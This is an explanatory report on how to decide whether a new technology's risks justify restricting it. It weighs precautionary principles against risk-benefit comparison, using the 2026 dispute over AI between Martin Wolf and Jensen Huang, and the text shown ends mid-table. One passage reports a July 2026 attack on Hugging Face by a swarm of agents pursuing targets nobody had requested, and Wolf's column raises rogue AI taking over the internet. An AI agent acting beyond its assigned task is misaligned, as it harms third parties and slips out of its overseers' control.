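# When risks justify restricting a new technology: precaution and risk-benefit comparison

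## The question and the terms it uses

A restriction on a technology is a rule that bans, delays, licenses, caps or withdraws it. Governments license nuclear reactors and keep new medicines off the market until trials are complete, but people drove cars on public roads for decades before any law required seat belts. Lawyers, economists and philosophers have long debated when the risks of a new technology justify restricting it. In autumn 2026 the technology in dispute was artificial intelligence (AI), especially systems that carry out tasks on computers and networks without a person approving each step.

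That September, the Financial Times columnist Martin Wolf argued that slowing AI is rational when the risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain. His column, which The Irish Times carried as *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, backed a call by Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, to pace the technology's development. Wolf thought that even without human extinction, swarms of rogue AI programs taking over large parts of the internet would be bad enough. He accepted that the worries might turn out to be grossly exaggerated, or that society might survive a disaster and learn from it, as Britain did when it began to regulate drugs in the 1960s after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. But he also thought the catastrophe might be so severe that nobody could act on the lesson.

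Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, took the other side. In July he said Washington should stop letting "science fiction" influence its AI policy and warned against restricting the technology because of scenarios that have not materialised, according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*. He saw a greater danger in scaring workers and companies away from using AI. By September he put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at zero, Hong (2026) reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*.

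Each side doubts the other's motives. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* pointed out that Nvidia sells more chips when AI faces fewer restrictions, and Huang has accused some AI companies of hoping for regulations that favour them. Wolf raised a similar suspicion about the companies whose call he supported, that they might want a cosy cartel with captured regulators. These suspicions are good reasons to check each party's claims, but they don't show whether the danger is real.

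### Three questions inside the dispute

Huang and Wolf disagree about what follows from the risk of AI, but they are closer on whether the risk exists than the phrase "science fiction" suggests. Huang told CBS that concerns about AI safety are legitimate and that the industry should go as fast as it can, "but not faster than we should". At an event in London in October, he called the technology "powerful and potentially dangerous", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Says US ‘Absolutely Must’ Work With China*. He also said he would stop supplying chips to a customer that was building unsafe AI, though only after talking to the company, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI*. Wolf has written that AI brings opportunities as well as great dangers.

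It helps to pull apart three questions which this kind of argument tends to run together:

- Does the risk exist?
- Does it outweigh the benefits?
- Which restriction, if any, would reduce it at tolerable cost?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the next. Surgery under general anaesthetic carries a real risk of death, and most patients who need an operation are right to accept it. A risk can also outweigh the benefits even when every available rule would make things worse, for instance by moving the work to a less careful developer in another country. Wolf has no doubt that the risk deserves a restriction, but guessed that little would be done, because the companies cannot restrain themselves and governments will plead national security.

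Much of what Huang says is also about which restriction to choose. He regards safety as mainly an engineering problem and wants companies held to existing law before legislators write new rules for AI. *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Huang's view that lawmakers should regulate products instead. Someone could accept all of this and still think the risk of catastrophe is well above zero. "Science fiction", by contrast, is a claim about whether the risk exists, and using it as a reason against any new rule skips the two questions in between.

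### The range of restrictions

A ban is the strictest kind of restriction. People who take "restrict" to mean "ban" will find most proposals unreasonable, so this report needs to describe the milder kinds too.

| Restriction | What the rule does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Forbids making, selling or using the technology | Many countries forbid asbestos in new buildings |
| Moratorium | Stops work for a period, or until some condition holds | In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain gene-splicing experiments until scientists had assessed the hazards |
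| Licence | Lets an operator go ahead only after an authority approves | A nuclear power station needs a regulator's licence before it starts up |
| Staged release | Widens access in steps, with a check after each | A new medicine goes to a small group of volunteers before large trials begin |
| Speed limit | Caps how fast people may use or develop the technology | Road traffic laws cap the speed of cars |
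| Recall | Takes a product back after sale | Carmakers call in vehicles to replace defective airbags |

Amodei's proposal, as Wolf describes it, includes common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress. These limits are hard to keep if competitors ignore them. In June, Wolf (2026) had already argued for a pact between the United States and China in *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*.

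Huang's position also includes a restriction, though he does not present it as one. He told the interviewer Ezra Klein that laboratories should not ship models they cannot control, and he backed auditors (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, recalled his earlier remark that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control, and judged it close to the pacing proposals. Under a licence, an outside authority judges whether the developer has control, whereas Huang's rule seems to leave that judgement to the developer unless the auditors have the power to stop a release.

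Legal liability can also reduce risk, without restricting a technology beforehand. Wolf also argued in *We have to manage the AI revolution* (The Irish Times, 2026) that owners and managers should face criminal and civil penalties for damage that AI causes. The prospect of a penalty can make a company more careful. But the deterrent is limited by what the company can pay, and it depends on courts still working after the harm.

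### Risk, uncertainty and two kinds of mistake

In everyday speech, "risk" covers any danger. Economists often use it more narrowly, following a distinction Frank Knight drew in 1921. Under *risk*, people know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, at least roughly. An insurer with decades of claims data can estimate how many drivers in 10,000 will crash next year. Under *uncertainty*, people may know what could happen but have no sound basis for assigning probabilities.

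Catastrophe from AI falls under uncertainty. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse, and his description of such estimates as a "wild guess". Huang objected that the number is not grounded in science. He is right that no data support it, but none support his own far more confident estimate of a zero chance that the world ends by 2030. The two estimates do not strictly conflict, because Hinton's has no such date attached. Wolf argued in June that uncertainty "justifies readiness, not complacency".

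Where there are probabilities to work with, the usual way to combine them is *expected value*: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, then add up the results. Take a technology that brings a benefit *B* if it turns out safe and a loss *L* if it does not, and let *p* be the probability that it does not. The expected value of permitting it is

(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*.

Suppose that the only alternative is a complete ban, which brings neither benefit nor loss. Then permission is the better choice whenever *p* is smaller than *B* / (*B* + *L*). If the possible loss is nine times the benefit, the break-even probability is 10%. If the loss is 99 times the benefit, it is 1%. This model is very crude, because real choices include delays and partial measures, but it shows why someone who thinks disaster unlikely may still favour restriction if the loss is large enough. It also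 implies that a person who accepts Hinton's lower figure of 10% should still permit the technology if the possible loss is less than nine times the benefit.

The two quantities in the formula correspond to two ways of getting the decision wrong. A *mistaken restriction* holds back a technology that would have been safe enough, so the benefit *B* is lost. A *mistaken permission* lets through a technology that turns out to do unacceptable harm, *L*. Statisticians would call these a false positive and a false negative. Approving thalidomide was a mistaken permission. Delaying a good medicine for five years is a mistaken restriction, and the patients who die in the meantime rarely learn that it could have saved them. Mistaken restrictions are therefore harder to see and probably easier to underrate. Huang's worry about scaring people away from AI concerns this kind of loss, although a false alarm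 can cause it even without a restriction.

Restricting a technology too little can also lead to restricting it too much later. John Thornhill argued in *Going faster will only slow AI down* (The Straits Times, 2026) that without stronger safeguards, a disaster could set off a public backlash and regulatory overreaction. If so, even someone who cares only about getting AI's benefits has a reason to want some restriction early.

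### Harms that cannot be undone and harms that come together

Expected value treats a loss as a number, and two kinds of loss fit that treatment badly.

*Irreversible harm* is harm that nobody can undo or compensate for. Every death is irreversible for the person who dies, so we need to say whether we mean irreversible for a person or for a society. After a fatal car crash, a society can still redesign the road. Thalidomide permanently injured thousands of children, but Britain could still change its drug laws afterwards. The catastrophe in Wolf's worst case leaves nobody able to learn from the mistake and correct it, which is what his title refers to.

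*Correlated failure* means that many units fail together from one cause, so the losses do not average out. If 1,000 machines each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and they fail independently, about ten will fail and the count will almost never go above 20. If instead they all run the same software, and each year there is a 1% chance that a hidden flaw stops every machine at once, nothing happens in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 fail in the remaining year. The average is ten failures a year in both cases. An insurer could cover the independent failures out of premiums, but the shared flaw might bankrupt it. A long record without failures is also weaker evidence of safety in the second case, because one would expect such a record even with the flaw present.

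### Who has to prove what

When evidence is limited, a decision often depends on the *burden of proof*, the rule on who must show safety or danger. The maker of a new medicine must show that it is safe and effective before selling it. Makers can sell most household goods without first showing this, and an authority that wants to stop the sale of a product must show that it is dangerous.

Much of the quarrel over AI is about which side should carry the burden of proof. Huang puts it on those who want restrictions when he demands that nobody restrict AI over scenarios that have not materialised. Wolf's argument moves it to those who want to carry on at full speed. Mint's *Will NVIDIA supply chips to develop unsafe AI?* quotes Sunil Mittal, who heads the Indian company Bharti Airtel, doing the same by asking whether governments act only when an accident happens or before it. If Hinton is right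 that there is too little evidence to calculate precise probabilities, neither side can prove its case, and whichever side carries the burden will lose.

Precaution and risk-benefit comparison are competing frameworks for deciding when risks justify restricting a new technology. *Precaution* allows or requires action against a serious possible harm before anyone has proven the harm. Its versions differ in how much evidence is needed and how strong the response must be.

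*Risk-benefit comparison* is a way of judging a technology by weighing its expected harms against its expected benefits, relative to the available alternatives. A lost benefit counts as a harm like any other, and the comparison requires at least rough probabilities.

### Tools, automated systems and AI agents

Unlike cars and medicines, some AI systems decide what to do next, so it matters what kind of system a restriction covers.

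A *tool* does nothing until a person uses it, and the person decides what to do with the result. A drill is a tool, and so is a chatbot that only answers questions. An *automated system with one bounded task* acts without asking, but within limits its designers set in advance. A car's automatic emergency brake can stop the car when the driver has not reacted, but it cannot choose a different destination. An *AI agent* is an AI model connected to tools and networks so that it can act as well as answer. Given a goal, it works out the steps for itself. MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC* summarises remarks by Ian Buck of Nvidia, who distinguished agents from ordinary chat by their computing load, since agents break a task into smaller steps, use tools and call AI models repeatedly. An agent that acts without a person approving each step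 is an *autonomous system*.

The same model can be a tool in a chat window and an agent when connected to a company's servers. A rule can therefore limit what the model may access instead of restricting the model itself. Nvidia already offers one product that limits what agents can access and another that monitors them and is meant to contain their activity, according to MarketBeat.

How closely people supervise these systems in practice is a factual matter that can change quickly. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Nvidia CEO, Jensen Huang* agreed with Huang because current AI needs too much human guidance for people to lose control of it. That argument is hard to reconcile with the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents pursued targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

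## The argument from ordinary accidents

In 2016 about 40,000 people died on American roads, as the policy analyst Adam Thierer and a co-author noted in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. Hardly anyone responded by proposing to ban cars. People also keep flying and taking medicines, although they know that some of them will die as a result. The argument from ordinary accidents starts from cases like these and applies them to a new technology:

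1. Cars, aircraft and medicines kill some people every year.
2. Society is right to keep them anyway, because they do more good than harm.
3. So the fact that a technology will kill some people is not enough to justify restricting it.
4. The risks of the new technology are like those of cars, aircraft and medicines.
5. So the risks of the new technology do not justify restricting it.

The third step is true, but cars are not quite the right example. Governments license drivers and limit their speed, so cars only show that some deaths do not justify a ban. Ladders better show that some deaths do not justify milder restrictions either, since falls from ladders kill people every year and nobody needs a licence to climb one at home. Anyone who thinks every risk of death calls for a restriction would have to support restricting ladders too.

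The conclusion is a much stronger claim than the premise. Some risks are worth taking, but it doesn't follow that all of them are, any more than it does for debts. To infer "these risks are acceptable" from "some risks are acceptable", one has to show that the new technology resembles the old ones in the ways that made their risks acceptable.

### Compared with what?

The psychologist Paul Bloom gave the most careful version of the argument in *Death by AI*, published in July 2026. His first example is Kit Kat, a cat well known in San Francisco's Mission District, which a driverless Waymo taxi killed in October 2025. The New York Times covered the death twice. Some people see failures like this as grounds for taking the taxis off the streets.

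Bloom thinks they should be asking how AI compares with the alternatives. A car buyer who cares about safety asks how the Honda Civic's record compares with that of other cars on sale, not whether anyone has ever died in one. Several published studies have found that chatbots make medical mistakes, but Bloom would like to see how often human doctors do worse before anyone tells patients to avoid chatbots.

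Bloom blames two failures of rationality for the missing comparison. People give too much weight to vivid single cases, like parents who keep their children at home after a school shooting on the other side of the country. They are also attached to the way things are, so they end up comparing a new technology with perfection. To expose this second bias, Bloom imagines that taxis have always driven themselves and that someone proposes replacing them with human drivers, who sometimes drive drunk or assault their passengers. If the change would kill five more people a year in a city like San Francisco, few people would accept it without some large benefit in return. It is then hard to see why they should accept the same five deaths to keep human drivers.

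Driverless taxis would fail Bloom's test if they killed more people than human drivers do. His argument is about how to decide, and he allows that he may be wrong about the taxis. He also wants companies to fix known flaws, for instance by putting cameras under the cars.

The reversal is persuasive partly because a city can switch back. If it tries driverless taxis for a year and more people die, it can return to human drivers. When a step is irreversible, society has a reason beyond bias to prefer the status quo, since it can wait and still take the step later.

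### Permission by default

Bloom's comparison needs data on both options, and for a new technology the data may not exist yet. Thierer (2014), in *Permissionless Innovation*, proposed a rule for that situation. People should be free to experiment unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm to society, and society can deal with any other problems as they come up. This puts the burden of proof on those who want a restriction. In a later talk, *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (Thierer, 2017), he rested the rule on five claims:

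- Innovation matters more than anything else for long-run well-being.
- People learn by trial and error.
- Restrictions should be a last resort.
- Policy should respond to evidence of concrete harm and not to worst-case hypotheticals.
- Remedies after the fact are almost always better than controls in advance.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about learning. In *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, published in *Reason*, Thierer says that strict precaution would have banned planes, trains and automobiles, which were all dangerous at first and became safer through failures. He also stresses the harm that delay causes. He and his co-author blame the slow American approval of misoprostol, an ulcer drug, for up to 15,000 deaths.

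Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin defend a similar default in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Their "innovation principle" holds that the overwhelming majority of innovations benefit society and pose modest, reversible risks, so governments should encourage innovation and add guardrails where necessary. This argument from base rates seems a sensible starting point, but evidence about a particular case should outweigh the base rate. For example, a doctor who knows that most headaches are harmless still orders a scan for a patient with a sudden, violent one.

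All of these writers accept that some risks could justify a restriction. Castro and McLaughlin accept precaution for nuclear power, because a mistake there could be catastrophic. Thierer (2019), in *How Much Precaution Is Wise*, accepts limits on owning uranium and bazookas. He also finds permits for aircraft and drugs easier to defend than bans, since permits still allow some innovation.

The scope of Thierer's exceptions depends on whether a risk must meet all of his criteria or only one. In 2019 he wrote that bans are justified when a risk is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible *and* potentially catastrophic. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Thierer, 2022) gives almost the same list as grounds for the most extreme controls, but joins the items with *or* and adds direct threats to life and limb. Under the 2019 wording, an unlikely catastrophe never justifies a ban,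 however bad it would be, whereas the 2022 wording would justify the most extreme controls on anything that can kill, including cars. Thierer presumably means something in between, which is where the dispute about AI catastrophe lies. He counts autonomous weapons as an exception, but thinks it would be imprudent to ban all new AI technologies because of a possible "Terminator scenario".

### Known and bounded accidents

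The claim that a new technology is like cars depends on facts about cars so familiar that people rarely state them, including that we know how often cars kill people.

The early car had no accident record either, so it would be unreasonable to demand a known accident rate before anyone may use a technology. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky attacked that demand in *Trial Without Error* (1979), days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. He pointed out that people who must know how something will turn out before they do it can do nothing new, and that the steam engine would never have met such a standard. The argument from ordinary accidents requires only that early use reveal the accident rate without causing intolerable harm.

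Small trials can reveal a system's failure rate if its parts fail independently. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* explains that engineers can calculate how often individual parts fail and install spares, but that failures may become more likely in unknown ways when the parts of a complex system are closely coupled. A trial with 100 units could then understate the danger from a million.

Car accidents are also *bounded*. A crash kills people in the car and perhaps a few nearby. The risk theorist Nassim Taleb, with Read and colleagues, relies on this limit in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) to answer people who compare every danger to crossing the road. A pedestrian who steps out at the wrong moment may die, but the mistake does not spread, and others may learn from it to look before crossing. The paper calls it "an inappropriate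 ego trip" to equate risks to one's own life with risks to civilisation.

"The Precautionary Principle" (Taleb et al., 2014) separates local harm, which stays where it occurs, from systemic harm, which spreads and may end in *ruin*, a loss from which the system cannot recover. For local harm it recommends ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. The distinction corresponds to the statistical one between thin-tailed and fat-tailed distributions. In a *thin-tailed* distribution, no single event matters much to the total. For example, no one day could account for 99% of a year's heart attacks. In a *fat-tailed* distribution, such as deaths from pandemics or losses from financial crises, the largest event can outweigh all the others together. Road deaths are thin-tailed, so last year's count is a good guide to next year's.

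Most writers accept some version of the distinction but disagree about how it applies to particular technologies. Taleb and colleagues think ordinary cost-benefit analysis can handle nuclear power in small quantities, but they want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which they fear could spread irreversibly. Castro and McLaughlin use nuclear power as their example of justified precaution and say that scientists almost unanimously consider modified crops safe. Thierer thinks precaution led to deaths in both cases, citing Japan's decision to abandon nuclear power after the Fukushima accident and the long obstruction of golden rice, a crop engineered to combat vitamin A deficiency. Much of this disagreement is therefore about biology and engineering rather than philosophy.

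### Failures that combine

Even bounded accidents can add up to a disaster if they happen together. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow studied how small failures combine inside a single system, such as a nuclear plant, and argued that the complexity of some systems makes failures inevitable. Extra warnings and safeguards may even produce new kinds of accident, because they add complexity. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

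Perrow named two properties of a system that make a major accident more likely over time. *Normal Accidents*, a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), defines both. A system is *complex* when no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action. It is *tightly coupled* when a process, once started, has to finish within a certain time, which leaves people little chance to step in. Road traffic is mostly loosely coupled, since a driver whose engine makes a strange noise can pull over. A motorway pile-up in fog is an exception, though it too stops after some number of cars.

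Perrow's theory does not by itself show that many separate systems will fail at once. Simultaneous failure requires a shared cause, or links through which one system's failure can spread to others. Financial firms had such links before the crash of 2008. According to Taleb and colleagues, the firms had grown more dependent on one another during decades of calm, and people misjudged the risk because they relied on that calm record.

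### Surviving a mistake and correcting it

Wildavsky defended trial and error because he thought safety came from learning from mistakes over time. The first models of a technology are rarely reliable, and experience removes their faults. If fewer people try a technology, there are fewer mistakes to learn from and more faults remain. He contrasted *anticipation*, preventing harms before they occur, with *resilience*, the capacity to recover from them afterwards. He argued that a society that tries to anticipate every conceivable harm uses up the resources it would need to deal with harms it did not foresee. Wildavsky also held that the same things can both protect and harm people, so removing a danger usually removes some protection too. The American think tank AEI has since applied this point to debates about AI safety.

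But Wildavsky never treated trial and error as a rule for everything. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe, society would need to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover. A decade later, in *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky again accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In his 1979 letter, he applied the same idea to energy. He wanted a variety of sources, so that no single failure would leave the country helpless, and he would have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the industry.

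This brings him closer to Taleb than their reputations suggest. Taleb and colleagues also think that progress comes from tinkering, as long as the mistakes stay small, because local failures, unlike global ones, provide information for improvement. He and Taleb disagree about how often a technology risks a global failure.

A mistake is easiest to correct when society can simply withdraw the technology, as it did with thalidomide. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a tension that scholars have recognised since the 1970s. A new technology is easy to stop, but little is known about its risks. By the time its harms are clear, millions of people may depend on it, which makes it harder to withdraw.

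Nobody could withdraw cars quickly, because whole cities now depend on them, but seat belts, airbags and better roads have made them safer. So the argument from ordinary accidents does not strictly require that a technology can be withdrawn, as long as it can be repaired. Some technologies may allow neither. Taleb and colleagues point out that once a modified crop has bred with wild plants, nobody can separate the two again. Software that anyone can copy raises a similar worry.

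### Who bears the risk, and under which rules

Comparing total harms with total benefits does not show how they are distributed. This is the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's main objection to ordinary risk-benefit analysis. A factory's benefits may exceed its harms even if the benefits go to its owners and customers and the harms fall on its neighbours. Hansson presumes that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, and asks what could override it. Requiring unanimous consent would be too strict, because any one person could veto a road or factory. He proposes that imposing a risk on someone is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

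Road traffic comes fairly close to this. Most drivers who endanger others face the same danger themselves and benefit from being able to travel, and many countries make them buy insurance that pays their victims. The standard fits much less well for a child who lives beside a busy road and whose family has no car.

Restrictions impose risks on people too. Wildavsky insisted that the real question is who will bear what kind of risk, and he argued that paying more for alternatives to nuclear energy would hurt the poor. A patient who dies waiting for a drug never consented to the delay either. So fairness gives no general reason to prefer restriction. Fairness matters more when a risk reaches people who never used the technology, and compensation is impossible if nobody is left to receive it.

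Finally, cars and aircraft owe part of their safety record to regulation. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) asked why nuclear power, toxic chemicals and other risky civilian technologies had produced no catastrophe in the United States despite close calls, and whether this was just luck or at least partly the result of deliberate protection. To the extent that protection explains a good safety record, the record is not evidence that protection is unnecessary.

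Thierer and his co-author reply that AI is already regulated. Victims can sue over defective products, and American agencies oversee AI in medicine, in securities trading and on the roads. That is a good answer for a driverless car or a diagnostic program, but a weaker one for a harm that falls outside every agency's field or is so large that no defendant could pay for it. And even if the new technology is like a car in every other way, the comparison supports treating it as society treats cars, with licences, speed limits and recalls, rather than leaving it unrestricted.

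Some of these conditions matter more than others. If the harm from any one accident is limited and society can correct its mistakes, not knowing the accident rate is a temporary problem. If a single accident could cause unlimited harm, insurance and a clean record help little. Fairness is a separate matter, since a technology can be well understood and easy to repair, yet its use can still be unfair to the people it endangers.

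### Equal numbers of expected deaths

The argument from ordinary accidents depends heavily on accidents being bounded and on people learning from them, as an invented example shows. Technology A causes 40,000 separate fatal accidents a year, each with one victim. Technology B has a 1 in 200,000 chance each year of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. Since 8 billion divided by 200,000 is 40,000, both have the same expected number of deaths in the first year.

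| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths in the first year | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Most likely death toll over 50 years, if nothing improves | 2 million | None |
| Chance that everyone dies within 50 years | None | About 1 in 4,000 |
| Fatal accidents to study after 10 years | About 400,000 | Almost certainly none |

Investigators can work out why A's victims died and change the design. If those changes cut deaths by just 3% a year, the total over 50 years falls from 2 million to about 1 million. B offers no such data. Even ten years without a disaster would be weak evidence that the assumed risk is right, because that record would be 99% likely if the true risk were 1 in 1,000 a year, 200 times the assumed figure. Engineers could still test B's components and study near misses, but this helps only if there are warning signs before a disaster.

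Yearly risks also accumulate. Let *p* be the chance of disaster in any one year, and suppose that it stays constant and that the years are independent. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one disaster in *n* years is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A 1% yearly risk of disaster compounds to about 39% over 50 years. Taleb and colleagues conclude from this kind of calculation that anyone who keeps taking small chances of ruin will eventually be ruined, so we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as inevitable. The mathematics is right if the risk stays constant, but ruin can take a very long time. B would need about 139,000 years to reach a 50% chance of disaster. The risk may also fall. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total chance of disaster never exceeds 2%. Repeated exposure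 is therefore a strong reason to worry about a yearly risk of 1% that nobody knows how to reduce, but a much weaker reason to worry about B.

Someone could reply that A and B are equally bad, because equal numbers of expected deaths should count equally. A death is no worse for the victim if others die at the same time. And if a government spends twice as much to prevent one expected death from B as it spends to prevent one from A, it will save fewer lives on average than it could have. Wildavsky made the related point in 1979 that a proper risk assessment already weights each outcome's probability by how bad the outcome would be, so adding "let's be conservative" counts the badness twice.

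This reply is right about double counting, but it assumes that the assessor has counted the whole loss. Unlike A, B would also end every institution and prevent every later generation, and a figure of 8 billion deaths includes neither loss. The review *Beyond Body Counts* reports that Perrow resisted judging catastrophes by the death toll alone. Including these further losses is not double counting, and they make B worse than A in expectation. How much worse depends on the value of future generations, which philosophers dispute.

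Taleb and colleagues go further and treat the loss as infinite, so that no benefit could outweigh it. This seems too strong, because it would make a 1 in 200 trillion chance of ruin just as unacceptable as a 1 in 200 chance. They exempt risks from processes that have occurred in nature trillions of times without ending life on Earth, but no new technology has a record like that.

The reply also relies on the figure of 1 in 200,000, which nobody could have measured in practice. B causes ten times as many expected deaths as A if the true figure is 1 in 20,000, and a tenth as many if it is 1 in 2 million. Fifty years without a disaster would be consistent with either figure. Someone who thinks the two equally likely should average B's expected deaths under each, which gives about five times A's.

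## Precautionary principles and the objections to them

Precautionary principles, which call for action before anyone has proven harm, grew out of cases where officials waited too long. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as an example. By the time scientists had shown that it caused lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

### From the North Sea to Wingspread

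West Germany developed the precautionary principle in the 1970s in response to acid rain and the pollution of the North Sea, according to *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025). In 1987, ministers at a London conference on the North Sea declared that they might have to control the most dangerous substances before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" had established a causal link.

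The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992. Under it, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment.

In January 1998, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists met at the Wingspread conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin, and signed a more demanding statement. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. It places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. It also calls for an open and democratic process that examines every alternative, including no action.

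### Weak, strong and super-strong versions

The precautionary principle has more than twenty definitions. Kaivanto compares three of differing strength. The Rio Declaration is his weak version and the Wingspread Statement his strong one. His super-strong version is a 2002 formulation by the environmentalist Brent Blackwelder, under which authorities should prevent an activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

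| | Weak (Rio) | Strong (Wingspread) | Super-strong (Blackwelder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of harm | Serious or irreversible damage | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Significant damage to health or the environment |
| Evidence needed | A threat, without full certainty | A threat, without full proof of cause and effect | A risk of uncertain nature or likelihood |
| Cost | Only cost-effective measures, within each state's capabilities | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
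| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On the proponent, with no stated standard | On the proponent, who must show that the damage will not occur |

The super-strong version has a higher threshold of harm than the strong one, which makes it less strict in that respect, but its standard of proof is very strict. Kaivanto notes that proof beyond reasonable doubt, the highest standard in American courts, means a probability above 99% but below 100%, whereas Blackwelder's wording, read literally, requires 100%. No study can provide that certainty, since even a trial of 10,000 people in which nobody suffers harm only rules out, with 95% confidence, a risk above about 3 in 10,000.

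Drug approval shows that a strong version of the precautionary principle can work when developers carry the burden of proof but the standard is low enough for them to meet. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) explains that monitoring continues after approval because trials cannot reveal every effect. Under the super-strong version, a regulator could never approve a drug that might cause significant damage.

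### One invention and three verdicts

Suppose a company invents a coating for water pipes that kills bacteria and would prevent 2,000 deaths a year from contaminated water. Traces of the coating wash into the water. In two of five laboratory studies, high doses made fish infertile, and nobody knows what decades of drinking the water would do to people. A cheap filter at the tap removes nearly all the traces.

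Under the weak version, extended from the environment to human health, the government may not use the conflicting studies as a reason to delay requiring the filter. The company can sell the coating in the meantime. Under the strong version, the company must provide evidence that the coating is safe, and the government should take precautions until it does, perhaps by allowing the coating only in a few towns where doctors monitor the residents. The Wingspread text sets no standard of proof, so one regulator might accept a three-year trial and another might require thirty years. The super-strong version requires a ban, which would never end if the regulator applied the wording literally. Over ten years, the ban would lead to about 20,000 deaths.

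The weak version is easy to apply here because the filter is cheap. Without a cheap filter, the Rio text would give the government much less guidance, because it rules out one excuse for delay but does not specify which measures are worth their cost.

### Whether the strong version forbids everything

A ban on the coating also threatens human health, since people would continue to die from contaminated water. If the strong version applies to every threat to health, it counts against both the ban and the coating. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this objection in *Precautions & nature*. He argues that the principle, read literally, threatens to be paralysing, "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". He thinks it seems to offer guidance only because people look at some of the risks and ignore the rest. He thinks no reasonable person could object to the weak versions.

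A defender could reply that the principle applies to new activities and not to the rules that restrict them. That would make the principle consistent, but then the 20,000 deaths would not count, which is hard to defend in a principle meant to protect health.

A better reply is that governments have options besides allowing or banning a technology. *The PP and innovation*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes a regulator who has to decide whether to approve the first steam engine but already knows about global warming. The regulator could refuse and give up the enormous gains of industrialisation, authorise the engine on condition that its effects are regularly reviewed, or start with small pilots. The OECD concludes that precaution should address how people deploy a technology as well as whether they may. This removes much of the paralysis, but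 it also brings precaution closer to risk-benefit comparison, because the regulator has to compare the risks and benefits of a pilot and a periodic review to choose between them.

Some critics call the weak version trivial, because nobody thinks that governments need certainty before they act. But people have argued for waiting. In 1991, Vanuatu's ambassador Robert van Lierop told climate negotiators that small island states could not wait for conclusive proof, as some had suggested they should. "The proof, we fear, will kill us," he said, in a speech quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025).

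### Peterson's proof of incoherence

The philosopher Martin Peterson made a more technical objection in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). He proved two theorems meant to show that no version of the principle can serve as a rule for choosing between actions. He claimed that the principle contradicts other requirements of rational choice, not that it contradicts itself. His framework assumes that the decision-maker can tell which outcomes are more likely than others, without exact probabilities, and that some outcomes are bad enough to count as "fatal".

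Two pesticides illustrate the first theorem. They are equally likely to cause a disaster, but one is more likely to save the crop. Peterson's first version of the principle treats two acts as equally good if they are equally likely to have a fatal outcome, so the pesticides are equally good. But he also assumes that an act is better if a bad outcome becomes less likely and everything else stays the same, which makes the more effective pesticide better. Defenders of precaution can avoid this contradiction fairly easily, because precaution is compatible with using the crop as a tie-breaker.

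The second theorem is harder to escape. Here the principle tells people to prefer the act that is less likely to have a fatal outcome, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad, that their chances are not negligible and that the difference in likelihood is large enough. Peterson combines it with three other requirements:

- *Dominance*: an act is not worse than another if its outcome is at least as good whatever happens.
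- *Total order*: a person can rank all the acts, and the ranking contains no circles.
- *The Archimedean condition*: if a good outcome becomes less likely relative to a less good one, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.

The last condition causes the trouble, as one can see from an example in Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*.

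| Outcome | +10 | +5 | −5 | −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Second gamble | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

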